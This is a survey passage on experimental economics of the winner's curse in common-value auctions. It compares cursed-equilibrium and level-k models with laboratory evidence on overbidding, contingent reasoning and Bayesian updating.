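By the 1990s, experimenters had shown that people shade their bids too little in common-value auctions, but they had not shown exactly what mistake causes this. Two later models turned the informal explanations into predictions of how much people would overbid. In both models, bidders choose the best bid given their beliefs about their rivals, and they overbid because those beliefs are wrong. Experimenters then tested this explanation by having people bid against rivals whose behaviour they already knew.

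### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe players who correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. These players choose as if there were a probability c, between 0 and 1, that the others' actions had nothing to do with what they know. When c is 0, players infer everything they should from those actions, and the model is the same as ordinary equilibrium. When c is 1, they infer nothing, and Eyster and Rabin call them fully cursed.

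Their first example is a used car on sale for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and agrees to the price only if the car is worthless, so a buyer with c = 0 refuses to buy. A fully cursed buyer correctly expects the seller to agree half the time, but thinks the seller's decision has nothing to do with the car's quality, and so expects the car to be worth $1,500 on average. Other buyers expect it to be worth $1,500 × c, so they buy if c is above two-thirds.

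In the takeover problem, the companies a buyer can get for an offer of b are worth 0.75b to the buyer on average. A fully cursed buyer expects 75, the average for all companies, and a partly cursed buyer expects something in between. The buyer therefore believes that the expected payoff is

(b/100) × [(1 − c) × 0.75b + 75c − b].

A cursed buyer's perceived expected profit is largest when the offer is 150c/(1 + 3c), where c is the degree of cursedness. That offer is 30 at c = 0.5 and 37.5 at full cursedness (c = 1). But most people offered between 50 and 75, and Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that even full cursedness predicts offers that are too low. Practice did not close the gap, as the average offer fell only from 57 to 55 over the 20 rounds of Ball and colleagues' experiment.

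Ignoring adverse selection does not by itself explain these offers. A fully cursed buyer still weighs the price against the chance that the seller accepts. This buyer expects to earn 14.1 on average from an offer of 37.5, but only 9 from an offer of 60 and nothing from an offer of 75. Someone who offers 60 must be making another mistake, such as settling for a price that seems to benefit both sides without checking whether a lower one would be better.

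Samuelson and Bazerman suggested that buyers may instead act as if the seller knew no more about the value than they do. Such a seller would accept any offer above 50, so the best offer would be just over 50. Cursed equilibrium rules out this belief because it assumes that buyers know how often the seller will accept each offer.

The model does better at predicting the direction of people's mistakes. If the company were worth three times as much to the buyer as to the seller, the best offer would be 100, but a fully cursed buyer would offer only 75. This buyer would not realise that sellers of more valuable companies accept only higher offers. Holt and Sherman (1994) tested this kind of prediction by changing the range of possible values. The company was always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, and a computer played the seller.

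| Value to the seller | Best offer | Fully cursed offer | Average offer made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

People offered too much, about the right amount or too little, as the model predicts. A taste for winning could not explain the low offers in the last row. But where the model predicts a mistake, people's offers were about 40% further from the best offer than a fully cursed buyer's would be, so again something besides cursedness must have affected them.

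### One mistake in small and large groups

In the standard auction model, a cursed bidder makes only part of the correction for winning. The predicted bid in a second-price auction is

x − (1 − c) × e(N−2)/N,

and in a first-price auction, ignoring the small term Y, it is

x − e + c × e(N−2)/N.

A fully cursed bidder treats the signal x as a private value and so bids x in the second-price auction and x − 2e/N in the first-price auction.

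If c is 0.5 and e is 12 in a first-price auction with four bidders, everyone bids x − 9 and the winner earns 1.8 on average. With seven bidders, everyone bids about x − 7.7 and the winner loses 1.3 on average. With c at 0.5 and any value of e, winners make an average profit in groups of up to five and an average loss in larger ones. Experimenters had found losses mainly in large groups. Eyster and Rabin show that the same mistake in groups of every size would produce this pattern, so it need not mean that people think differently in large groups, as some experimenters had suspected.

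They also prove that in most second-price auctions any positive c leads to losses once there are enough bidders. In the standard first-price auction, 22 bidders are enough when c is 0.1.

When Eyster and Rabin estimated c from the bids in Kagel and Levin's 1986 study, it averaged 0.51 with four bidders, 0.41 with five, 0.64 with six and 0.54 with seven, so the mistake doesn't appear to get worse in larger groups. With three bidders, however, c averaged 1.63, which is impossible for a probability. People also overbid in first-price auctions with private values, where they have nothing to infer from winning, but Eyster and Rabin attributed all overbidding to cursedness. This inflates c most in small groups. With three bidders, even full cursedness raises bids by only a third of e, so a little overbidding for other reasons raises the estimate a lot.

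Second-price auctions are harder to reconcile with a fixed c. Partly cursed bidders should lower their bids somewhat when rivals are added, and only fully cursed bidders should leave them unchanged. In Kagel and colleagues' auctions, bids did not fall when rivals were added. Yet the small groups made a profit, and four fully cursed bidders would have lost money. Cursed equilibrium does not describe people who subtract the same amount from their signals no matter how many rivals they have.

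### Level-k bidding

Cursed equilibrium assumes that bidders know how often their rivals make each bid. Experienced bidders might know this, but beginners have had no chance to learn it. Crawford and Iriberri therefore used a level-k model, in which people start from a simple guess about their rivals and reason forward a step or two. A level-1 bidder chooses the best bid against imagined level-0 rivals, who do not think strategically, and a level-2 bidder does the same against level-1 rivals.

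In the main version, level-0 rivals bid at random, regardless of their signals. A level-1 bidder who expects this has no reason to infer anything about the item's value from winning. In a second-price auction, this bidder bids the value that their own signal suggests, as a fully cursed bidder would. In the standard first-price auction, a level-1 bidder with signal x thinks each rival is equally likely to bid anything from x − 2e to x + 2e. The best bid against such rivals is x − 2e/N, which is also the fully cursed bid.

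The two models therefore attribute the same overbidding to different mistaken beliefs. A fully cursed bidder knows how often rivals bid high or low but doesn't realize that those bids depend on the rivals' signals, while a level-1 bidder is wrong about both. Both models assume that the bidder correctly works out the best bid given these beliefs.

The models differ about more sophisticated bidders. Level-2 bidders know that their rivals' bids depend on signals, and expect those rivals to overbid. If a level-2 bidder wins against such high bids, the rivals' signals must be very low, so level-2 bidders shade more than in equilibrium. With e = 12 in a second-price auction, they bid x − 8 against three rivals and x − 10 against six, while the equilibrium bids are x − 6.0 and about x − 8.6. Crawford and Iriberri also allow for level-0 rivals who bid the value they estimate from their own signals.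 In a second-price auction, a level-1 bidder facing these rivals bids the same as the level-2 bidder above.

Crawford and Iriberri fitted the level-k and cursed-equilibrium models to inexperienced bidders' first five bids. In first-price auctions, they classified 59% of 51 people as level-1 bidders who expected rivals to bid at random. Cursed equilibrium fitted these data slightly better when c could differ between people. The level-k model fitted clearly better in a set of two-bidder second-price auctions, where they classified 65% of 23 people as the same type of level-1 bidder. The level-k model can also explain some overbidding in private-value auctions, where cursed equilibrium predicts the same bids as ordinary equilibrium.

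### Signals that add up to the value

Those two-bidder auctions came from an experiment by Avery and Kagel (1997). A computer draws two signals, x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4, and the item is worth V = x + y. One bidder sees x, the other sees y, and each knows only the range of the signal they don't see.

A naive bidder adds the average of the other signal to their own and bids x + 2.5. In equilibrium, a bidder assumes that the two bids are nearly tied, so the other signal is also about x, and bids 2x. A cursed bidder bids (2 − c)x + 2.5c, where c ranges from 0 (equilibrium) to 1 (naive). Compared with equilibrium, naive bidders bid too much when their signals are below 2.5 and too little when they are above it. The table compares these predictions with the lines that Eyster and Rabin fitted to the bids, 2.95 + 1.00x for beginners and 2.02 + 1.31x for experienced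 bidders.

| Signal | Equilibrium bid | Naive bid | Beginners | Experienced bidders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| 2.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.45 | 5.30 |
| 4.0 | 8.00 | 6.50 | 6.95 | 7.26 |

Beginners raised their bids by about one unit for each unit of signal, as naive bidders would, but bid nearly half a unit more than naive bidders at every signal. Experienced bidders, who had taken part in 25 auctions, bid closer to equilibrium. The best estimate of c was 1.48 for beginners and 0.63 for experienced bidders. The estimate for beginners is again above 1, which is impossible for a probability, partly because some of them bid more than x + 4, the most the item could be worth.

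*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports Avery and Kagel's own estimates, which were similar: 2.64 + 1.13x for beginners and 1.99 + 1.34x for experienced bidders. Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium bid for both groups, but rejected the naive bid only for experienced bidders.

If both people bid naively, the winner still earns 0.5 on average, half the equilibrium profit of 1. But the winner loses money whenever both signals are below 2.5, which happens a quarter of the time, whereas in equilibrium the winner never loses.

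The design also rules out some other explanations. People can't be overconfident about their signals, since each signal is exactly one part of the value. Risk aversion doesn't change the equilibrium bid. Eyster and Rabin concede that people may simply prefer bids near the middle of the possible range, which would also lead people with low signals to bid too much and people with high signals to bid too little. But this preference can't explain the results of standard auctions, where people bid too much whatever their signal.

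In another treatment, one of the bidders received an extra 1 for winning. In equilibrium, the favoured bidder always wins, because even this small advantage forces the other bidder to be much more cautious. Naive bidders would add 1 to their bids and win about 78% of the time. Favoured bidders actually won between 62% and 71% of the auctions, so here too people behaved more like naive bidders than equilibrium ones.

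These auctions are good evidence that people allow too little for what winning implies, but not that they have wrong beliefs about their rivals. Someone might know that a rival with a low signal bids low, and still not use this when estimating the value. Koch and Penczynski point out that it is hard to separate what bidders believe, whether they can reason conditionally, and whether they choose the best bid given their beliefs.

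### Bidding against one's own earlier bids

In *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) tried to separate mistaken beliefs about rivals from other causes of the winner's curse by having people bid against their own earlier bids. They used a two-bidder second-price auction in which each signal is a whole number from 0 to 10 and the item is worth the higher of the two signals.

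The best strategy is to bid one's own signal. The item is worth at least that much, so a bidder who bids less can only miss a profitable purchase. If nobody bids below their signal, bidding above one's own signal can't help. Suppose someone with a signal of 3 bids 6 and wins at a price of 5, the rival's bid. The rival's signal is at most 5, so the item is worth no more than the price. Overbidding makes sense only for someone who thinks rivals sometimes bid below their signals.

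A fully cursed or level-1 bidder with signal x bids the average value given that signal alone, which is (x² + x + 110)/22. The bid is 5 for a signal of 0, about 6.4 for a signal of 5 and 10 for a signal of 10.

The participants were 134 economics students at Ohio State University. In part I, they bid against each other in 11 auctions, receiving each possible signal once, without learning the results. In part II, each of them bid against a computer that copied their own bids from part I. If the computer drew a signal of 4, for example, it bid what the person had bid with a signal of 4. The 62 people in the main treatment had to remember their earlier bids, but another 46 could see a list of them. The remaining 26 could not bid below their signals in either part, and they knew that their rivals couldn't either.

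People who overbid because of wrong beliefs about their rivals should bid less in part II. For example, someone who bid like a fully cursed bidder in part I would have bid 5.00, 5.09 and 5.27 with signals of 0, 1 and 2. If they have a signal of 2 in part II and bid 5.27 again, they can win only if the computer's signal is 0, 1 or 2, and they would then pay at least 5 for an item worth 2. Anyone who takes their own earlier bids into account can see that they should bid less than 5.27.

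Ivanov and colleagues found little sign that people lowered their bids when playing against their own earlier bids, even when those bids were on the screen. People who were not allowed to underbid overbid about as much as the others, although they had no reason to expect low bids from their rivals. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that wrong beliefs about rivals probably do not cause the winner's curse.

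Ivanov and colleagues also considered how the two models might still hold despite these results. People might follow a fixed rule, such as bidding the average value given their own signal, without forming any beliefs about rivals. The models would then describe the bids correctly but not the reasoning behind them. People might also know how their rivals bid but fail to use this when estimating the value. Ivanov and colleagues thought this possible, but pointed out that it differs from the formal model of cursedness, in which players reason perfectly from wrong beliefs.

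### Two replies

In *A Comment on “Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?”*, Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) objected that Ivanov and colleagues had misused theoretical arguments and that belief-based models are consistent with some of the observations.

In *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) repeated the main treatment and argued that people had little reason to bid precisely. If a rival bids their signal, every bid at or above one's own signal earns the same on average, even a bid of a million. The winner pays the rival's signal, which is never more than the item is worth, so people who had bid their signals in part I could bid anything higher in part II without losing money.

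Camerer and colleagues assumed that people choose better bids more often but not always. In their model, the probability of choosing bid b with signal s is

exp[λU(b|s)] / Σ exp[λU(a|s)],

where U is the expected payoff and the sum covers all possible bids a. When λ is 0, people bid at random, and as it rises they choose the best bids more and more reliably. If many people bid at random, a high bid by a rival says little about the rival's signal, so it becomes sensible for others with low signals to overbid.

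Participants in the new experiment overbid much less than Ivanov and colleagues' participants had, but the pattern was similar. The median bid was around 3 to 5 for signals below 5 and slightly above the signal for higher signals, and it changed little between the two parts. Camerer and colleagues estimated their model from the bids in part I, and it correctly predicted that bids would change little in part II. The model fitted better when they combined these errors with cursed or level-k beliefs.

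Failing to adjust cost bidders little. A person who bid like a fully cursed bidder in part I and repeated those bids in part II would have earned about 3 units less, on average over the 11 auctions, than by switching to bidding their signals. Those 3 units were worth about $1.50, and people in the main treatment earned an average of $18.53 for the whole session. Some people who did not lower their bids may have thought it wasn't worth working out how.

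Camerer and colleagues therefore weaken the case against wrong beliefs as an explanation for overbidding, but they do not provide strong evidence that this explanation is right. Random errors alone can produce much of the overbidding in this game, so the game is not a sensitive test of what people believe. Many of Ivanov and colleagues' participants also bid more than 100 at least once, over ten times the most the item could be worth, so some of them may not have understood the task. Still, it is telling that people adjusted their bids so little even when they could see their own earlier ones.

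### Neglecting what rivals know

In *Decomposing the winner's curse*, Nagel, Niederle and Vespa (2025) also had people bid against computers that copied their own earlier bids. Cohen and Li report that Nagel and her coauthors found evidence against taking cursed beliefs literally, and they cite the paper among recent experimental papers that attribute much of the winner's curse to trouble with contingent reasoning.

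Cohen and Li's own theory still assumes that bidders ignore what rivals' bids reveal, but it does not require them to predict correctly how rivals will bid. They see a tension in cursed equilibrium, since people with enough experience to know how rivals bid should also have noticed their own costly mistakes. Their method starts with every possible bid and repeatedly removes those that a bidder who ignores this information would never choose, given rivals' remaining bids.

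In Avery and Kagel's auction, this leaves only the naive bid after one step. A bidder who ignores what the rival knows thinks the item is worth x + 2.5 on average whether or not they win. In a second-price auction, bidding that amount is then best whatever the rival bids, as it would be with a private value. Bidders who draw the correct conclusions from winning could justify any bid from x + 1 to x + 4 by some belief about the rival, so to arrive at 2x they must also predict correctly how the rival will bid.

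For two-player games, Cohen and Li show that every choice their theory allows is also a level-1 choice against some level-0 rival. But level-2 players draw correct conclusions from what they expect others to do, while cursed players keep making the same error however far ahead they reason. The theory gives almost the same predictions as full cursedness in the experiments they examine, so those results can't distinguish the two. It also explains the high offers in the original takeover problem no better than full cursedness does.

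Cohen and Li prefer to think of cursed players as overlooking the link between their own payoffs and what others know, without holding false beliefs about how others behave. This view fits the experiments in which people bid against themselves, but they accept that their theory doesn't cover those experiments or similar mistakes in tasks with no other players.

Another way to test this is to tell people what winning would have revealed. *Pre-Analysis Plan for Overbidding and Beliefs in Common-Value Auctions* (Breig and Rosato, 2024) describes an experiment in which five people each receive a signal between $0 and $5 and bid on an item worth the sum of the five signals. After bidding, they learn how their signal ranks and state the most they would pay for the item, with the price chosen at random. This second task has no rival bidders, so their beliefs about other people's bids don't matter.

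Someone who learns that their signal is the highest should value the item at about $10 less than if the same signal were the lowest. In a pilot with ten people, the difference was $4.74. For the second-highest signal, the difference should have been about $7.50 and was $3.92. The participants adjusted their valuations in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have. Ten people are too few to be sure, but if the result holds in a larger group, some overbidding would remain even among bidders who remembered that the winner tends to have the highest signal.

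### Learning from rivals who quit

In ascending auctions, bidders can also draw inferences from when their rivals quit. If signals are positively related, cursed equilibrium and ordinary equilibrium both predict that sellers earn the most from ascending auctions, less from second-price auctions and the least from first-price auctions. But when Levin and colleagues ran ascending auctions with beginners, sellers usually earned less than in first-price auctions. Eyster and Rabin suggest that people find it easier to connect bids with information when they can see the bids than when they have to imagine them.

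*A Winner's Blessing?* (Rosato, 2026) describes a different mistake that would also reduce the seller's revenue. The bidders in the model allow for the winner's curse and learn from rivals who quit. Their only mistake is to assume that a rival who quits had learned nothing from earlier exits.

In Rosato's example, Ann, Bob and Carol bid for a vintage watch that each hopes to resell. Suppose the watch is worth the sum of their signals, which are 3 for Ann, 2 for Bob and 1 for Carol. At first, each should plan to stay until the price reaches three times their own signal, so Carol quits at 3 and the others correctly infer that her signal is 1. If Bob reasons correctly, he then stays until the price reaches 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is what the watch would be worth if Ann's signal were also 2. Ann wins and pays 5 for a watch worth 6.

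In Rosato's model, Bob thinks that Ann still plans to quit at three times her signal. If she quit at a price of 4.5, he would infer that her signal was only 1.5 and value the watch at 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5. He therefore quits at 4.5, and Ann pays half a unit less. But Ann would also have lowered her limit after Carol quit, so if she quit at 4.5, her signal would be higher than Bob thinks.

With more bidders, these errors build up. If four bidders have signals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the item is worth their sum, the winner should pay 9. In Rosato's model, the second bidder to quit does so at 6 instead of 7, and the others infer that this bidder's signal is 1.5 instead of 2. This makes them too pessimistic, and the winner pays about 7.3.

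The same person wins as in ordinary equilibrium, so the winner gains everything the seller loses. Sealed bids don't change, because bidders can't see their rivals quit. Rosato therefore shows that an ascending auction earns the seller less than a first-price or second-price one when signals are independent and there are at least three bidders. When signals are positively related, the exits also help raise the price, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

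Some experimental evidence suggests that bidders make this mistake. Rosato cites Kirchkamp and Moldovanu (2004), who ran auctions with three bidders. After the first bidder dropped out, one of the remaining two could work out the value directly from that exit, while the other had to work out how the exit had changed a rival's plans. People bid closer to equilibrium in the easier role.

But the mistake can't be the main reason for the low revenue in Levin and colleagues' auctions with beginners. Winners in Rosato's model earn more than the equilibrium profit, whereas most groups of beginners lost money on average, and even very experienced winners never averaged more than the equilibrium profit. If those bidders did misread their rivals as Rosato describes, other mistakes must have raised the price enough to at least cancel out the effect.

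## Experiments on reasoning about hypothetical events

Bidders in an ascending auction can see a rival drop out and learn from it. In a sealed-bid auction, the informative event is winning, and bidders have to work out what winning would imply about the item's value before they know whether they will win. Many experimenters now think the main difficulty is that people can often draw the right conclusion from an event they have seen, but fail to draw it from one they have to imagine. Economists use the term contingent reasoning for working out what would be true if a certain event occurred.

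Contingent reasoning is one of four steps towards a good bid. A bidder has to estimate the item's value from their signal, adjust that estimate for what winning would imply, predict how rivals will bid, and choose a bid that balances the chance of winning against the profit from winning. A mistake in any step can make the bid too high. Experimenters have tried to find out which steps cause overbidding by removing some of them from the task.

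### The takeover problem without a seller

Charness and Levin turned the takeover problem into a card game, so participants didn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. In the version closest to the original problem, participants saw 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards face down and shuffled them. Participants named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Otherwise they neither paid nor received anything. The 388 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each played 60 rounds, split between two versions of the game.

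As in the original problem, every positive bid loses money on average. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the versions, and between 60% and 92% of bids were above zero. These bids are lower than the 50 to 75 that most people offer a seller, but people still made the same mistake when there was no seller.

In another version, the cards were worth 20 to 119, so the best bid was 40, which made a small profit. This addressed the possibility that people bid above zero only because bidding zero is dull. At least 83% of bids were still too high, and the average bid was 63 with brief instructions and 68 with detailed ones. Random bids would also have been too high more often than too low, because 40 is near the bottom of the range. But about 20% of random bids would have been too low, compared with 15% and 9% of actual bids.

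Charness and Levin then simplified the arithmetic by making half the cards worth 0 and the other half 99. A bid of 50 is pointless here because it buys the same cards as a bid of 0 and costs more. The only sensible choice is between bidding 0 and bidding 99, which gains 49.5 or loses 99 with equal probability. Participants mostly understood that bids in between were pointless, since 83% to 91% of their bids were 0, 99 or 100, but only 30% to 59% of bids were 0. Those who bid 99 lost an average of about 25 a round, twice as much as someone who bids 68 in the 100-value version.

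This result is hard to explain with cursed equilibrium, even if one treats the computer as a seller. A fully cursed bidder thinks that a card is worth 74.25 on average, whatever they bid. They therefore expect to get a card for free half the time if they bid zero, and to lose money every time if they bid 99. The theory thus predicts the correct bid of zero, and Charness and Levin show that level-k reasoning does too.

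In the original 100-value version, more detailed instructions with extra examples raised the share of zero bids by 18 or 19 percentage points, and playing the two-value version first raised it by 13 to 15. Bids hardly changed over 30 rounds, however. This may be because two reactions roughly cancelled out. When a bid failed to buy a card, participants were twice as likely to raise their next bid as to lower it, but after a loss, more than half lowered it.

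The most effective simplification was to describe the consequences of each bid. Charness and Levin asked 86 other people to choose one of four gambles, each matching a possible bid in a two-value game. With card values of 0 and 99, for example, a bid of 99 was replaced by an equal chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. With these values, 85% chose the gamble that matched the best bid. With values of 20 and 119, 75% did so, whereas 49% to 58% of bids were correct in the card game with the same values.

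Most people who bid 99 therefore probably did not want the gamble they were taking and had not realized that their bid was one. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because people chose a gamble only once but played the card game for 30 rounds, and some switched between 0 and 99, perhaps for entertainment.

### Seeing an event or imagining it

Given a list of gambles, people no longer have to imagine that their bid succeeds or work out what that would imply. Esponda and Vespa (2014) separated these two difficulties in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, using a vote instead of an auction. A computer draws a red or blue ball, and a participant who cannot see it votes on its colour along with two computerised voters. The participant earns money if the majority is right. If the ball is red, both computerised voters vote red. If it is blue, each votes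 red with some probability and blue otherwise.

The participant's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. So the participant should always vote blue, even if red balls are more common. Participants have to imagine the disagreement when everyone votes at the same time, but if they vote last and have seen the other two votes, they only have to realise what it means. *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning* (Levin, Peck and Ivanov, 2015) points out that imagining a decisive vote is very similar to imagining a winning bid.

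Between 50% and 80% of Esponda and Vespa's participants voted wrongly, depending on the feedback they received. The mistakes came mainly from failing to learn from an imagined disagreement. Participants did much better when they had seen an actual disagreement.

In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) asked whether people struggle with hypothetical reasoning because they have several cases to consider or because they don't know which case is real. They modified the takeover problem by replacing the one company of uncertain value with two companies of known value. The buyer names one price for both.

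If the two companies are worth 20 and 119, for example, a buyer who offers a price of 20 gets only the cheaper one and gains 10. A buyer who offers 119 gets both, losing 89 on one and gaining 59.5 on the other. The buyer of a single company that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 119 compares the same numbers, each with a probability of one half. Yet people chose the best price considerably more often with two companies, when nothing was uncertain. *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) cites this experiment among several in which uncertainty seems to be a crucial obstacle to contingent reasoning.

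In an experiment by Moser (2019), participants bid in a common-value auction in which naive bids can be too high or too low. Some of them then learned whether their bid had won, and could change it. They were more likely than the others to avoid both kinds of mistake. However, as Ngangoué and Schotter note, a bidder who has already won can only gain by bidding less. Winners could therefore work out which way to change their bids without considering what winning implies about the item's value.

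Breig and Rosato's experiment avoids this problem by changing what winning implies. Five people bid in each auction, and a prize is worth the sum of their signals. One auction has a single prize, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The other has four identical prizes, and each winner pays the lowest bid. A small change in a bid matters only in a near tie. With one prize, the tie is for first place, so the three bidders outside it have lower signals than the two in it, whereas with four prizes the tie is for last place, so those three have higher signals.

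For someone with a signal of $2.50, the middle of the possible range, this gives equilibrium bids of $8.75 for the single prize and $16.25 for one of the four. A person who ignores what winning implies would estimate the value at $12.50 in both auctions and bid that. In the pilot, people with this signal bid about $15.60 and $17.10 on average. They bid more for one of the four prizes, as in equilibrium, but the difference was only a fifth as large. The pilot was small, so this is at most a hint of how large the error is. Their bids for the single prize were also about $3 above $12.50, and ignoring what winning implies cannot explain that excess.

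### Conditioning on winning and predicting rivals

In most auctions, bidders have to imagine winning and predict how others will bid. Koch and Penczynski measured the effect of each difficulty with and without the other. Their 182 participants, at the University of Mannheim, bid against each other in pairs for an item worth between 25 and 225. One bidder's signal of its value was 3 too high and the other's was 3 too low, but neither knew which they had. Someone with a signal of 125 knew the item was worth either 122 or 128. Participants could bid up to 8 above or below their signal.

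If both bidders subtract the same amount from their signals, the one with the higher signal wins, so the item is worth 3 less than the winner's signal. In equilibrium, both bid 8 below their signals.

Koch and Penczynski then designed another game with the same equilibrium, in which bidders do not need to make this inference. Both bidders know that the item is worth either 122 or 128, for example, and three rules settle the outcome:

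- A bidder who bids at least 6 more than the other wins, and the two values are equally likely.
- A bidder who bids at least 6 less than the other gets nothing.
- If the bids are less than 6 apart, each bidder has an even chance of winning, and the item is worth 122.

The last rule states what bidders in the ordinary auction have to work out. To remove the need to predict rivals, the researchers also had people play both games against a computer. Participants knew the computer always bid its signal in the ordinary auction and the midpoint of the two values in the game with explicit rules. They learned no results until they had made all their decisions.

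The table shows how far the average bid was from the best one, on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium bid, or the best reply to the computer, and 1 is bidding at random.

| | Explicit rules | Ordinary auction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer rival | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Human rival | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Having to condition on winning added 0.18 against a computer, and having to predict a human rival added 0.20 under the explicit rules. Together they added 0.52, more than their sum of 0.38. A bidder with no idea what the rival will do cannot easily work out what winning would imply about the item's value.

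Other results support this explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Koch and Penczynski report that 27 of 50 people in the ordinary auction bid close to the best reply when they faced the computer. But 17 of these 27 had previously bid so high against a human that no belief about the rival could have justified it. These 17 could respond to a known strategy but apparently had not formed a belief about an unknown one. Under the explicit rules, people also bid 0.15 closer to equilibrium against a human if they had already faced the computer. Much of the difficulty in predicting a rival may therefore be in forming a first guess at all.

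When people bid against each other, 61% of winners lost money in the ordinary auction, compared with 32% under the explicit rules. But the two games differ in more than the need for contingent reasoning. Both bidders see the same two values in only one of the games. The explicit rules are also very different from those of a normal auction, so some people may have bid differently just because the game was unfamiliar.

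### Asking the right question and calculating the answer

Conditioning on winning has two parts. Bidders have to ask what the item would be worth if they had the highest signal, which takes no calculation. They also have to work out the answer, which requires Bayesian updating, or revising probabilities correctly in light of new information. With e = 24 and six bidders, the item's expected value is about 17 below the highest signal. Levin, Peck and Ivanov suspected that even people who asked the right question would underestimate this difference.

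To make the question more obvious, the experiment used a Dutch auction, in which a clock shows a falling price until someone stops it and buys the item. A bidder who is about to stop the clock can see that nobody else has, which suggests that the others have lower signals. In a silent version, the price kept falling until everyone had stopped the clock, and bidders learned only afterwards who had stopped it first. Other participants submitted ordinary sealed bids. In theory, people should bid the same amount in all three formats.

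The next table gives the results for groups of six, who took part in up to 30 auctions. Shading is the amount by which the highest bidder bid below their signal, as a share of e. It should be about 1 in equilibrium. If everyone shades equally, the winner breaks even on average when shading is 0.71. In equilibrium, winners would have made an average profit of 6.48 when e was 24.

| | Dutch auction | Silent Dutch auction | Sealed bids |
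| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 126 | 117 | 94 |
| Shading, first five auctions | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Shading, last five auctions | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Shading, all auctions | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Winner's average profit when e was 24 | −2.38 | −7.04 | −5.74 |
| Went bankrupt | 26% | 40% | 38% |

The visible clock helped, especially at the start, but the silent clock did not, so the falling price alone does not explain the improvement. Levin and colleagues also ran the three formats with private values, where there is no winner's curse, and found no differences among them. The other two formats caught up with the Dutch auction later, mainly because more of their aggressive bidders went bankrupt.

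Before the auctions, participants answered questions about two cards, one black on both sides and the other black on one side and white on the other. The computer picked a card at random and showed one of its sides at random. If that side was black, the chance that the hidden side was also black was two-thirds, because two of the three black sides were on the all-black card. About 60% of those who saw a black side said the chance was one half.

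The other kind of question tested reasoning without probabilities. Participants had to say how much an expert would pay to see the visible side before guessing the colour of the hidden side, if a correct guess won her 60 euros. The correct answer is nothing, because black is the best guess whatever she sees, but more than half of the participants said at least 30 euros.

Levin and colleagues compared the answers with bids in the silent and sealed-bid auctions, controlling for college entrance test scores. Among people who had seen a black side in the first question, those who updated in the right direction in both probability questions shaded their bids by an extra 0.29 of e. People who made larger errors about the expert's payment shaded less. Neither skill made a difference in the private-value auctions, which suggests that both help specifically with the winner's curse.

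This evidence is weaker than the evidence from comparing formats. Of those who saw a black side first, only 9% met the standard for good updating, and better answers did not clearly lead to higher profits. Some participants may also have made errors because they misread the question about the expert and answered with her total expected winnings.

### Uncertain values and uncertain probabilities

In the experiments described so far, the first of the four steps was easy because a signal was already a reasonable estimate of the value. Ngangoué and Schotter made this step harder by auctioning lottery tickets to groups of four. Some tickets had a known chance of paying an unknown prize, and bidders received signals about the prize. Other tickets had an unknown chance of paying a known prize, and bidders received signals about the chance. They call the second kind of sale a common-probability auction.

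Suppose a ticket has a 40% chance of paying a prize, and a bidder's signal is that the prize is about 60 credits. The ticket seems to be worth 24 credits. A ticket that pays 40 credits with a probability of about 60% also seems to be worth 24. The equilibrium bids are the same too, so it should make no difference whether the prize or the probability is uncertain.

In the first of four experiments, which together involved 360 students at New York University, bids differed greatly depending on whether the prize or the probability of winning it was uncertain. When the prize was uncertain, the median bid was 13.6 credits above the ticket's expected payoff given the bidder's signal. When the probability was uncertain, the median bid was 3.8 credits below that payoff and close to equilibrium. These figures exclude 16 of the 107 participants, who often bid more than a ticket could pay. Most of them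 were in the auctions with an uncertain probability, but the difference remains substantial when they are included.

People in the common-probability auctions had not necessarily understood adverse selection. Winners in these auctions still lost an average of 10 credits per auction, compared with 24 in the other auctions. Winning was also only weakly related to a bidder's signal. The chance that the winner had the highest of the four signals was 28%, barely more than if the computer had picked the winner at random.

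Failure to condition on winning cannot explain the high bids for tickets with uncertain prizes either. In this design, the correction for having the highest signal is only 1 to 3 credits, and a bidder who ignored it would still have no reason to bid more than the naive estimate. The median bid was 13.6 credits above that estimate.

The other three experiments traced the problem to how people valued the tickets. When 104 students stated what they would pay for a ticket outside an auction, they gave nearly the same answers for both kinds, close to the expected payoff. Other students overestimated the payoffs of tickets with an uncertain prize when asked after taking part in 40 auctions, but were about right when asked before the auctions.

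Ngangoué and Schotter also asked these students to suppose that their signal was the highest of the four. Those who had been through the auctions gave the same estimates as before. Those who had not yet bid lowered their estimates by about 1 credit, but should have lowered them by 1.7. The students who had not yet bid therefore had some idea of what having the highest signal implies, but competing in the auctions seems to have made the others lose it.

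In the last experiment, 53 people learned that they had the highest signal and saw what the ticket was worth on average in that case. This lowered many bids for tickets with uncertain prizes, but much overbidding remained. Ngangoué and Schotter point out that these people faced rivals who bid far too much. They needed high bids to win against such rivals, but that did not make winning profitable.

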